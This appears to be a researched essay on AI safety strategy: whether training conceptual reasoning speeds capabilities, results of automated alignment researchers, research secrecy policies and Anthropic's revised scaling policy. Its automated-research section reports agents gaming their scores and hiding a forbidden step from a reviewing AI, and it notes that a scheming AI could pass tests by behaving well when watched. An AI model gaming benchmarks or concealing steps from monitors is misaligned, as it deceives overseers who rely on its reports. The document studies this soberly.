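*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a future in which no AI sabotages anything, but automated alignment research contains serious errors that neither people nor AIs detect, so developers build the next system in the false belief that it is safe. The paper expects this because alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. This is a good argument for making AI better at reasoning about such tasks, but also for being careful about how it is trained, because a model rewarded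 for arguments that human judges like may learn to persuade them instead of finding its mistakes.

### Does one kind of reasoning carry over to another?

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training AI on tasks that require good judgement but are easy to score, such as forecasting and making decisions in games with uncertain rules. They hope the gains will partly carry over to questions nobody can score, and they think substantial transfer between different kinds of training is very likely by the time AI is capable enough for a handover. The proposal depends on such transfer, but if forecasting practice improves an AI's judgement about alignment strategy, it could easily also improve its judgement about which training method to try next.

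There is some experimental evidence that training a model in one skill can improve another: models trained on logic problems also got better at unrelated mathematics tests. But logic and mathematics are similar subjects, and both have answers that a computer can check, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether training in philosophy would make a model better at machine learning.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index provides weaker but more relevant evidence. It combines three tests:

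- The first, with 60% of the weight, asks models to rate arguments about subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and compares their ratings with those of human experts.
- The second, with 20%, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, it shouldn't think that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.
- The third, also with 20%, has 407 questions on decision theory, mostly about agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or interact with near-copies of themselves.

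Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 on the first test, because human ratings are noisy, and close to 100 on the others. The highest realistic total is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 scored highest in August 2026, with 73.6. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' top models on many other benchmarks but not on this one, so conceptual reasoning is not just general ability.

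But scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 as companies released more capable models. Fable 5 already answers 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the limit of the first test in about a year. If ordinary progress produces these skills that soon, a special project can bring them forward only by months. However, a model could reach the test's limit and still have room to improve at the skill itself. Cooper herself rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could do very well by learning to agree with her. The team did check her ratings against other researchers' and found that people agreed with one another much more than models agreed with people.

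The index compares finished models that differ in size, data and training all at once, so none of this shows what happens when someone trains a model specifically in conceptual reasoning.

### How much alignment research can AI already do?

The case for improving AI's research skills is weaker where those skills are already good enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Public benchmarks already measured all ten, so the researchers could check whether a correction had worked without relying on anyone's opinion.

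Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about half an hour, received the model's scores and tried again. The agents shared their results and code. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another AI read their code to enforce this.

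On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a score from 60% to 90% would close three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The researchers rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

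The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They almost always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The agents cost about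 $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Its corrections closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten faults, not alignment as a whole.

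*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents needed no special training in safety to get these results. They used programming and experimentation skills that companies develop anyway, so for alignment problems with good tests, there is little reason to speed up capabilities further.

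The studies provide much less evidence about the conceptual work that Greenblatt, Stastny and Cooper have in mind. People had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them. For the fault of giving in to users, 98% of the agents' proposals were versions of a single published technique. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* was retitled to limit the result to "well-characterized" failures.

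There was also some reason to distrust the agents, because a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and others hid a forbidden step from the AI that reviewed their code. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Cheating would be harder to catch in philosophy, where there is no benchmark and a bad argument can look much like a good one.

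The same system, whose code Anthropic has published, could also do capabilities research. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or programming, the agents would look for ways to improve those scores instead.

### What result would settle the dispute?

A direct experiment would train one model in conceptual reasoning and compare it with another that had reached the same conceptual level through ordinary scaling. Researchers would test both on AI research tasks and on the abilities needed for scheming, such as evading a monitor. If the specially trained model did much worse on these tests, that would show that developers could improve conceptual reasoning separately. If the two models did about equally well, conceptual training would just be another way of making AI more capable. The researchers would also need to try the training method on AI research problems,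 because a method that had produced a narrow model could still be used to improve other skills.

One of the critics has said they would change their mind if they saw examples of narrow improvements in language models with no underlying method that works elsewhere. The experiment could supply such an example, but the result would have to hold in larger models, because transfer may increase as models become more capable.

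This would not resolve the disagreement about trust. To address it, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training models with worse supervision, or on shorter tasks, to see how quickly their behaviour deteriorates on work those supervisors couldn't have checked. They also suggest asking AIs to reproduce or improve on safety organisations' unpublished conceptual research, which the models can't have seen in training. If good behaviour barely depended on the quality of supervision, people would have some reason to rely on AI where they can't supervise it at all. But a scheming AI could pass both tests by behaving well whenever it suspected one, so developers would first have to rule out scheming in some other way.

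## Can the harm be avoided by keeping results private?

A researcher whose safety project might also make models more capable can finish the work and keep the results within a small group. This avoids harm only if the group keeps the secret and doesn't use the results to build more capable models itself. If an engineer at a frontier company finds a better training method and the company uses it, the engineer has advanced the frontier even if nobody outside reads about it. And even if the group keeps the secret, it delays other developers only until one of them makes the same discovery.

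### How results get out

An organisation can easily decide not to publish a paper or release code. It has less control over what its employees say at conferences, and even less over what they know when they change jobs. A nondisclosure agreement may stop a former employee from handing over a method, but they will still remember which approaches failed.

Sometimes competitors only need to hear that something works. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1 in 2024, but said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought well. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but after OpenAI's announcement it knew the idea worked.

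Conjecture's 2022 *Internal Infohazard Policy* tries to cover this kind of leak. Conjecture uses "infohazard" to mean information that could bring AGI closer if it spread. This includes code and new techniques for training networks faster. It also includes the news that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, a published technique for this purpose, because such news draws attention to the technique.

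Conjecture also calculated how quickly a secret becomes unsafe as more people learn it. If each person keeps the secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* people keep it with probability *p*^*n*. Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people, and the other figures come from the same formula.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
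| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

*My Mental Model of Infohazards* makes the more extreme claim that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone. But a secret doesn't have to last forever to be useful. Conjecture points out that secrets are easier to keep for a month than for ten years, so leaks matter less to people who expect AGI soon.

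### What became of MIRI's secret research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted one of the broadest secrecy policies in the field. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Soares and his colleagues were looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than neural networks, but they couldn't tell whether success would also help capabilities. Soares explained that a theory of alignment might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that users know how large an error could be, but doesn't make calculations any faster. A theory like that would be safe to publish as widely as possible. It might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognise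 a cat in a photograph by itself but helped people discover the machine learning that can. Soares favoured long delays before release because it may take years to find out which kind of theory one has.

He also worried that openness inhibited his colleagues' thinking. Many of them shied away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered, and he suspected that this ruled out most of the deep insights they were looking for. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy let them explore an idea before worrying about its safety, so MIRI expected the policy to speed up its research overall.

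MIRI also expected substantial drawbacks. It would get less criticism from outsiders, struggle to find and assess new researchers, and give donors less to judge it by. Donors still contributed more than $6 million in 2020. But MIRI had published research for years before it began keeping results private, and a new organisation with no published work might have raised less.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether his team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because the work was going too slowly. He didn't blame secrecy, and research of this kind often fails when it is public too. But outside critics might have helped him work out what had gone wrong, and other researchers can't learn much from a failure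 without seeing the details.

### Who decides what to keep secret?

Conjecture classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. A private project may be shared with certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and Redwood Research, and a public one may be shared with anyone. Each secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it. Employees sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company dismisses anyone, including its leaders, who leaks on purpose.

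When a project starts, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator", who was Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy, choose its secrecy level. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should begin as secret. Everyone working on a secret project and the coordinator must agree before it can become private. Publishing a private project requires the consent of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

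It makes sense for publishing a result to be harder than keeping it secret, because publication can't be undone. Choosing the level of secrecy at the start also helps because the researchers don't yet have an exciting result that would help their careers if they published it, so they have less reason to persuade themselves that publishing is harmless.

Readers of the policy mostly worried that it would be slow. Outside reviewers might take months to answer, and each person added to a secret project can also block its release. One reader thought Leahy would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew all the secrets and could discuss them with him. Another noticed that the policy had rules for handling dangerous ideas but little guidance on recognising them. Conjecture warned that secrecy can be stressful, especially for people whose friends are mostly colleagues, and that stressed people are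 more likely to leak.

### What does Anthropic withhold?

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks in general, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It distinguished this work from "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which checks how well those methods work. Anthropic had also trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing Claude only after the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

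These categories don't settle the most disputed cases. Anthropic puts RLHF in the second category, although it acknowledges RLHF's economic value. An Anthropic employee has said that the company doesn't consider any research area automatically safe to publish and weighs releases case by case, with a formal review for difficult ones. Outsiders can't tell how strict that review is.

The policy had a larger gap, which was that it restricted publishing research but not releasing models. Critics complain that Anthropic gave early investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier, then released models that it presented as doing so, beginning with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Even if the training methods stay secret, rivals can still learn from a new model what is possible, and the model brings in money for the next one. Any company also has a commercial reason to hide its methods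 from competitors, so secrecy is weak evidence that a company is trying to slow AI down.

Safety research can reveal useful techniques too. Anthropic published the code for its automated alignment researchers, and anyone could adapt it to work on capabilities.

### The argument over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed whether researchers should keep some of it private in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They saw three ways in which it could advance capabilities:

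- Making a model easier to understand might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no case where this had happened.
- A finding might inspire a new design, as Anthropic's work on induction heads had.
- Better tools might help developers find out faster whether a change to a model had worked.

They also worried that developers might train their models against published tests for deception. The models could then learn to pass those tests while still deceiving people in ways the tests didn't cover.

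Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to do most of the good and most of the harm. Someone who has published five minor results without causing harm therefore has little evidence that a major one will be safe. They advised researchers to match the audience to the risk. A researcher might share a new basic insight only with trusted colleagues at first, but could take further evidence for a known finding straight to a conference. Forums whose readers mostly care about alignment and public preprints fall between these two. But a researcher can't always control the audience. Neel Nanda's work on how small networks suddenly learn to generalise spread widely among academics after he described it on Twitter.

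The researchers consulted disagreed about whether to publish interpretability research. Ngo thought that publishing almost all of it was clearly good and that the community had much bigger things to worry about. Lucius Bushnaq thought that solving alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and he expected that knowledge to greatly increase capabilities. He wanted researchers to establish confidentiality agreements early, because building trust later could use up time when little was left.

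In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Soares described his ideal as a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing outside it. Its members would promise not to use their findings to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence much better. When someone asked a commenter who liked the idea how it could work across several organisations, the commenter could suggest nothing better than keeping results within one research group. The same commenter admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits, which includes the work on induction heads, but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". Someone replied that such work could attract many talented people to interpretability, but the commenter preferred to recruit them through invitation-only workshops.

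### Should people stop publishing ideas about AI?

In 2024 a writer on an effective altruism forum asked people to share ideas about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trusted, and to keep their ideas to themselves if they had nobody to confide in. The writer argued that far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, so a public idea will usually help the first group more, and that giving that group even a slight advantage is wrong. The writer admitted that this secrecy would slow alignment research, but thought the existing habit of publishing freely was worse.

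The main reply was that research by people who fear catastrophe generally helps safety more than capabilities. One critic supposed that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that the two groups are equally talented. On those assumptions, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10% even if every safety researcher switched to it. If safety researchers stopped publishing and worked half as fast as a result, their field would lose 50% of its progress.

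These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a month of capabilities progress may do more harm than a month of safety progress does good. Christiano's method of estimating side effects allows for that. Let *h* be the harm from safety research's side effects as a share of its benefit, and *s* the share of safety progress that secrecy would cost. If secrecy prevented all the side effects, open research would be worth 1 − *h* and secret research 1 − *s*. Secrecy would therefore be better only if

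*s* < *h*.

Christiano originally guessed that *h* was between 1% and 10%. At those values, secrecy that halved the speed of safety research would do far more harm than good. But some less favourable guesses put *h* at 100%, which would make even that much secrecy worthwhile. Leaks weaken the case for secrecy because safety research slows just as much, but only part of the harm is avoided.

Since *h* varies so much between projects, a single rule for all AI research is hard to defend. An unusually general insight may be worth withholding even if the average paper isn't. If Christiano's figures are right, Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to publish most work and restrict a few risky results makes more sense than withholding everything.

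### What does secrecy cost?

Secret research gets less criticism, and researchers who check only their own work can miss serious mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, a 2026 paper by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two interpretability papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared. If either team had kept its work private, nobody would have noticed the conflict. Lan and colleagues propose that researchers continuously review one another's work and develop shared guidelines for auditing experiments. A closed group could adopt similar rules, but it would have fewer people to find its errors.

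Groups that don't know about each other's results also waste time repeating them. Keeping results private especially hurts young researchers, because a public record of good work is the easiest way for someone without connections to get hired. Even established researchers can become isolated. One wrote that they couldn't properly explain their alignment plans without describing the AGI designs the plans were meant for, so they could discuss them with only a handful of people.

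Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the work is safe. A company could call a valuable training method an infohazard and keep using it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was being cautious or protecting a commercial secret. Conjecture's trusted outsiders provide a partial check, but its policy requires consulting them only when someone wants to publish. Someone outside the company would also need to look at projects that stay secret and ask what the company is using them for.

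### If it is too harmful to publish, is it worth doing?

Nanda thought that most research that could directly cause harm if published was probably not worth doing, and that choosing good projects mattered more than deciding what to publish. Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, mostly agreed. He allowed for exceptions, such as helping a more cautious developer compete, but wanted anyone doing risky work to have no financial stake in it.

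Their advice suits independent researchers best. If these researchers can't show a result to the people who build AI, it will rarely make real systems safer, and it may still leak. A safety team inside a company can apply a secret method to the company's own models, so its private work may be useful. But employees who own shares in the company would fail Casper's test, because they stand to gain if the method also makes those models more capable.

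## Is it acceptable to advance capabilities to help a more careful company lead?

Casper would make an exception for risky work that helps a more cautious developer compete. No other exception is as broad, because it could justify almost any capabilities project at the right company, including training the most powerful model in the world. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls the company's decision to build AI "a calculated bet". Pieced together from Anthropic's documents, the argument is:

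1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. A careful developer with frontier models can do safety research that others can't, set an example for rivals and get a hearing from governments.
3. Staying at the frontier requires capabilities work and revenue.
4. So capabilities work at a careful developer can lower the total risk.

Anthropic admitted in 2023 that advancing capabilities involves a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

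Suppose the company's capabilities work raises the chance that it leads by *q*, and brings dangerous AI *t* years closer. Let the risk of catastrophe be *r*₁ if the company leads and *r*₂ if a rival does, and let *d* be the amount by which a year of safety research lowers the risk. The work helps if

*q*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) > *td*.

If the work makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to lead, and its leadership cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, the work lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Carlsmith thought a year of safety research might lower the risk by 0.1 to 1 point, so a speedup of six months to five years would cancel the benefit. If the company's leadership cuts the risk only to 19%, a speedup of five weeks to a year would cancel it. Nobody has measured how much safer one company's leadership would be, so people have to judge from how the company behaves.

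### Does safety research need a frontier developer?

Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on large models. Large models differ from small ones in ways that are hard to predict, and the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as debate, work only with large models. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence.

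Christiano's experience with debate supports part of this argument. But researchers can study a frontier model without building it. METR tested GPT-4 before its release, although OpenAI decided how much access METR got. Some problems don't require a frontier model. Anthropic's automated researchers corrected faults in small open models, and the best methods also worked on somewhat larger ones. The case for a careful frontier developer is strongest for research that needs control over how a large model is trained.

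Even for that research, the company only has to build the model, not sell it, as Anthropic showed by holding back the first Claude. But sales fund the next model, which is why Anthropic calls commercial success central to its mission. Someone who accepts this reasoning has to consider the effects of the sales as well as the research.

### Does Anthropic speed up its rivals?

Several of Anthropic's founders sped up AI progress before they started the company. Anthropic says that in 2019 they worked out scaling laws showing that AI improves predictably with larger models and more data, and that their team then led the training of GPT-3. In September 2025 a post on an effective altruism forum called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". The writer admitted having implied that only safety-minded people were behind GPT, when others, including Ilya Sutskever, had also directed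 the scaling. Even so, the label fits the researchers' deliberate scaling of GPT-3.

It is harder to say how much Anthropic itself has sped up AI. The frontier models it has released since 2024 give rivals a reason to hurry. But if Anthropic didn't exist, many of its engineers and much of its funding would probably have gone to other developers. Its net effect on the pace of AI is therefore smaller than its output suggests, though it could still be large.

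People who act on the claim that someone will build powerful AI anyway make it more likely to be true. Anthropic's founders acted on it when they left OpenAI, and anyone who now thinks Anthropic is too careless could use the same argument to start another competing company.

### Have rivals and governments followed its example?

Anthropic's main attempt to set a standard was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy made if-then commitments to strengthen safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

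Anthropic (2026) claims that the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic can take only part of the credit for other companies publishing similar policies. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, had developed and promoted the idea with METR, outside the company. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also recalls that the first policy appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, which gave other companies another reason to publish one.

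But Karnofsky has noticed that lawmakers are much more willing to require practices that AI companies already follow. This is a good reason to want a careful company at the frontier, because a company with obsolete models could not show that a safeguard is practical for the leaders. So far the effect has been modest, and he doesn't think governments have come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

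Anthropic concedes that governments have acted slowly and that American politics has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, but it continues to lobby for its own proposals. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, warns that AI systems are automating AI research, which could worsen biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Critics say the company has also lobbied against strong regulation, and that its leaders publicly disparage the idea of a pause and then complain that nobody else will slow down. If they are right, Anthropic's success could do harm by giving it more influence over governments.

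### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

A careful company is worth helping only if it stays careful when that puts it at a disadvantage. For a while, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the company do things it might otherwise have neglected. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects, because the work required cooperation from busy teams with other priorities. A critic replied that anyone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, but admitted spending only about five hours thinking about the subject.

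Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Its remaining commitments to delay concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

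- It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

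These commitments don't cover a close race against a careless rival, even though that is when people most often argue that a careful company must keep up.

Anthropic's main justification is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an interview in which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

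Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models score well on most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but even an extensive laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

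This uncertainty also weakens an earlier part of the argument for helping a safer company lead. In 2023, Anthropic said that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, its job would be to prove this and warn others. Karnofsky now expects a long period in which the company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks that pausing alone during that period would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money.

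Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on it. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the requirements by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were not dangerous enough to trigger the requirements, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

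This candid admission counts against the idea that a careful company will judge its own models fairly. As its position at the frontier becomes more valuable, the company has more to lose by finding that a model is too dangerous to continue. Removing the penalty makes it easier for staff to report the risk honestly, but it also means the company can continue despite their report.

Critics disagree about how bad the change was. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but credited it with breaking them openly rather than quietly just before a release. Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's piece asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand, since an earlier statement would make his claim to have predicted this more convincing.

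A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes a more detailed complaint. The commenter had accused Anthropic of giving the impression that it wouldn't advance the frontier, then doing so. The commenter recalls employees replying, more than a dozen times, that the scaling policy, by contrast, was a real commitment that outsiders should hold them to. The commenter had also warned them that the company could not achieve the planned protection against state-backed hackers.

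Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue if others were rushing ahead. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. METR's exception was also conditional on the company telling its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Version 3.0 keeps part of that condition. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with them and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also explicitly approve the risk report.

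Anthropic says it had not yet faced a situation in which pausing alone would have made the world less safe. The change therefore shows that the company considered the downsides of such a pause in advance and decided not to commit to one, not that it abandoned a pause once one had become necessary. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, so the exact terms will probably change again.

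### What would a longer lead buy?

Under version 3.0, a lead is useful mainly because Anthropic has promised to use some of it for safety work. Suppose a researcher's work helps Anthropic get a highly capable model seven days sooner, and rivals get theirs three days sooner because they copy the idea or spend more to catch up. Anthropic's lead grows by four days. If the company waits all four days, the world loses seven days to prepare before the model exists and gains four days in which Anthropic can study it.

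If rivals gain a fraction *f* of the speedup, and a day with the finished model is worth *v* times as much as a day without it, the swap is worthwhile only if

*v* > 1 / (1 − *f*).

In the example, *v* must be greater than 1.75. If rivals gain nine-tenths of the speedup, *v* must be greater than ten. Christiano guessed that safety work close to catastrophe might be ten times as valuable as the work people were doing in 2023, so the swap could be good even if rivals copied much of the speedup. But only Anthropic's staff, and anyone they let in, could use the extra days. The gain also disappears if Anthropic isn't far enough ahead to wait, or if it thinks a rival is closer than the rival really is, which would be an easy mistake because companies know little about each other's unreleased models.

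### How much say does an employee have?

Some people join a careful company hoping to keep it careful. Under its policy, Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with most of its staff, lets them report violations anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, especially for someone who might later have to speak out, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decisions. An employee who disagrees can only object or leave.

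A few employees have clearly had a large influence. Karnofsky persuaded Anthropic to rewrite its most important safety policy, though he had helped invent such policies before he joined. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining to help design Claude's character. Anthropic credits him in Claude's constitution with writing significant parts of many sections and playing a core role in revising the text.

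Both men arrived with established reputations and were given work that suited them. An engineer who makes training runs more efficient has no similar way to influence when the company stops. Karnofsky does think scaling policies depend mostly on employees who take them seriously, and many ordinary employees with that attitude might together make a difference. But employees can be wrong about their own company, and those who assured outsiders that the old policy was binding presumably believed it.

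### Capabilities jobs and safety jobs at the same company

In 2023, Christiano judged that OpenAI had probably done more harm than good and that Anthropic was plausibly good on balance. He still wouldn't have chosen to do capabilities work for such a company himself. Soares was fairly confident that a large share of the people who advanced capabilities at companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and defended this by saying they also helped alignment, were doing more harm than good.

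The two judgements are compatible, because a company can do good overall while one more capabilities researcher there does harm. Anthropic's benefits might come mostly from its safety research and the example it sets for other companies, and it may already have as much capability as it needs for both. An extra capabilities researcher would then do little except speed up capabilities progress. The safer-leader argument justifies that researcher's job only if the company would otherwise fall too far behind to have any influence.

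The argument for taking a safety job doesn't depend on a more careful company leading. Someone who tests Claude for deception can do useful work whether Anthropic is first or third, and even if creating Anthropic was a mistake. Carlsmith, for example, thought a job inside a frontier company might be the best way for him to reduce the risk, though he said he was uncertain. He also continued to stress the danger of extinction and to support capability restraint. His work on Claude's character still helps Anthropic make a product people want, since customers care about that character too.

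Safety jobs are not always clearly separate from capabilities jobs. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, someone asked a critic of advancing capabilities why they had joined OpenAI. The critic answered that they tried to avoid advancing capabilities in their own work, but could always do better. Anyone considering a safety job at a frontier company could ask beforehand whether they would be allowed to turn down work that advances capabilities.

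Applicants also give personal reasons for taking roles that advance capabilities, such as learning useful skills. That argument applies mainly to junior employees, so it is a poor reason to stay for a whole career. 80,000 Hours says jobs at leading AI companies are worth considering, but warns that some could do substantial harm, so candidates need to assess each role. The experts whose anonymous views it collected disagreed about roles that advance capabilities.

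Being replaceable is a weaker reason to take a capabilities job than it looks. If someone equally good would otherwise take the job, the applicant does little harm by accepting it, but also does little to help the careful company lead. The applicant might still make a difference by being more willing than the next candidate to object or resign.

Money makes that willingness harder to keep. Carlsmith planned to live so that he could afford to leave Anthropic and to see its shares lose value, but he saw some continuing risk that the money would distort his judgement. A commenter asked why he was comfortable accepting shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe, which could cost him a fortune.

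Some employees intend to give their money away, which could pay for a lot of safety research outside the companies. But donations can create a conflict of interest for the recipients. Karnofsky says it may be hard to find impartial outsiders to review Anthropic's risk reports, partly because its employees could become major donors to the non-profit organisations best qualified to review them. An employee who plans to justify capabilities work by donating could avoid making this worse by funding groups that will never have to judge the company.

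## Who has stopped, and can researchers stop together?

Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had been there for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he had no shares that might have made leaving harder. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text, which is capabilities work by almost any definition. He had done this for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

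He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but said the company was "locked in a race to get there first" because it believed nobody else would act responsibly, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* reports. That is the argument for helping a careful company lead, which he had stopped believing.

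Coxon told an interviewer that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to grow until people skipped steps in overseeing their models. He wanted AI companies to coordinate, and thought a temporary pause in improving capabilities might be necessary.

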